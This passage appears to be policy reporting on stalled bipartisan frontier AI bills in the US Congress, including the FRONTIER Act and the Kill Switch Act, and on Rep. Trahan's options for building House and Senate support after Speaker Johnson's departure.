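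Having lead sponsors from both parties has not been enough to advance three frontier AI bills. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has not advanced since September 2025, the FRONTIER Act has been in committee for more than four months, and the Kill Switch Act has also stalled. Republican leaders controlled the schedule throughout, and Speaker Mike Johnson did not want new duties. His departure as Speaker removes that obstacle in the House. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told the Associated Press that she sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress".

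If Trahan goes ahead without Obernolte, she can probably still pass a bill in the House. His absence would hurt more at the White House and in the Senate, where she needs four Republicans. She might ask Maloy to take his place, since Maloy already supports a federal floor. That would keep a Republican name on the bill, but it would do little to satisfy Sen. Ted Cruz, who wants a federal law to limit what states can do.
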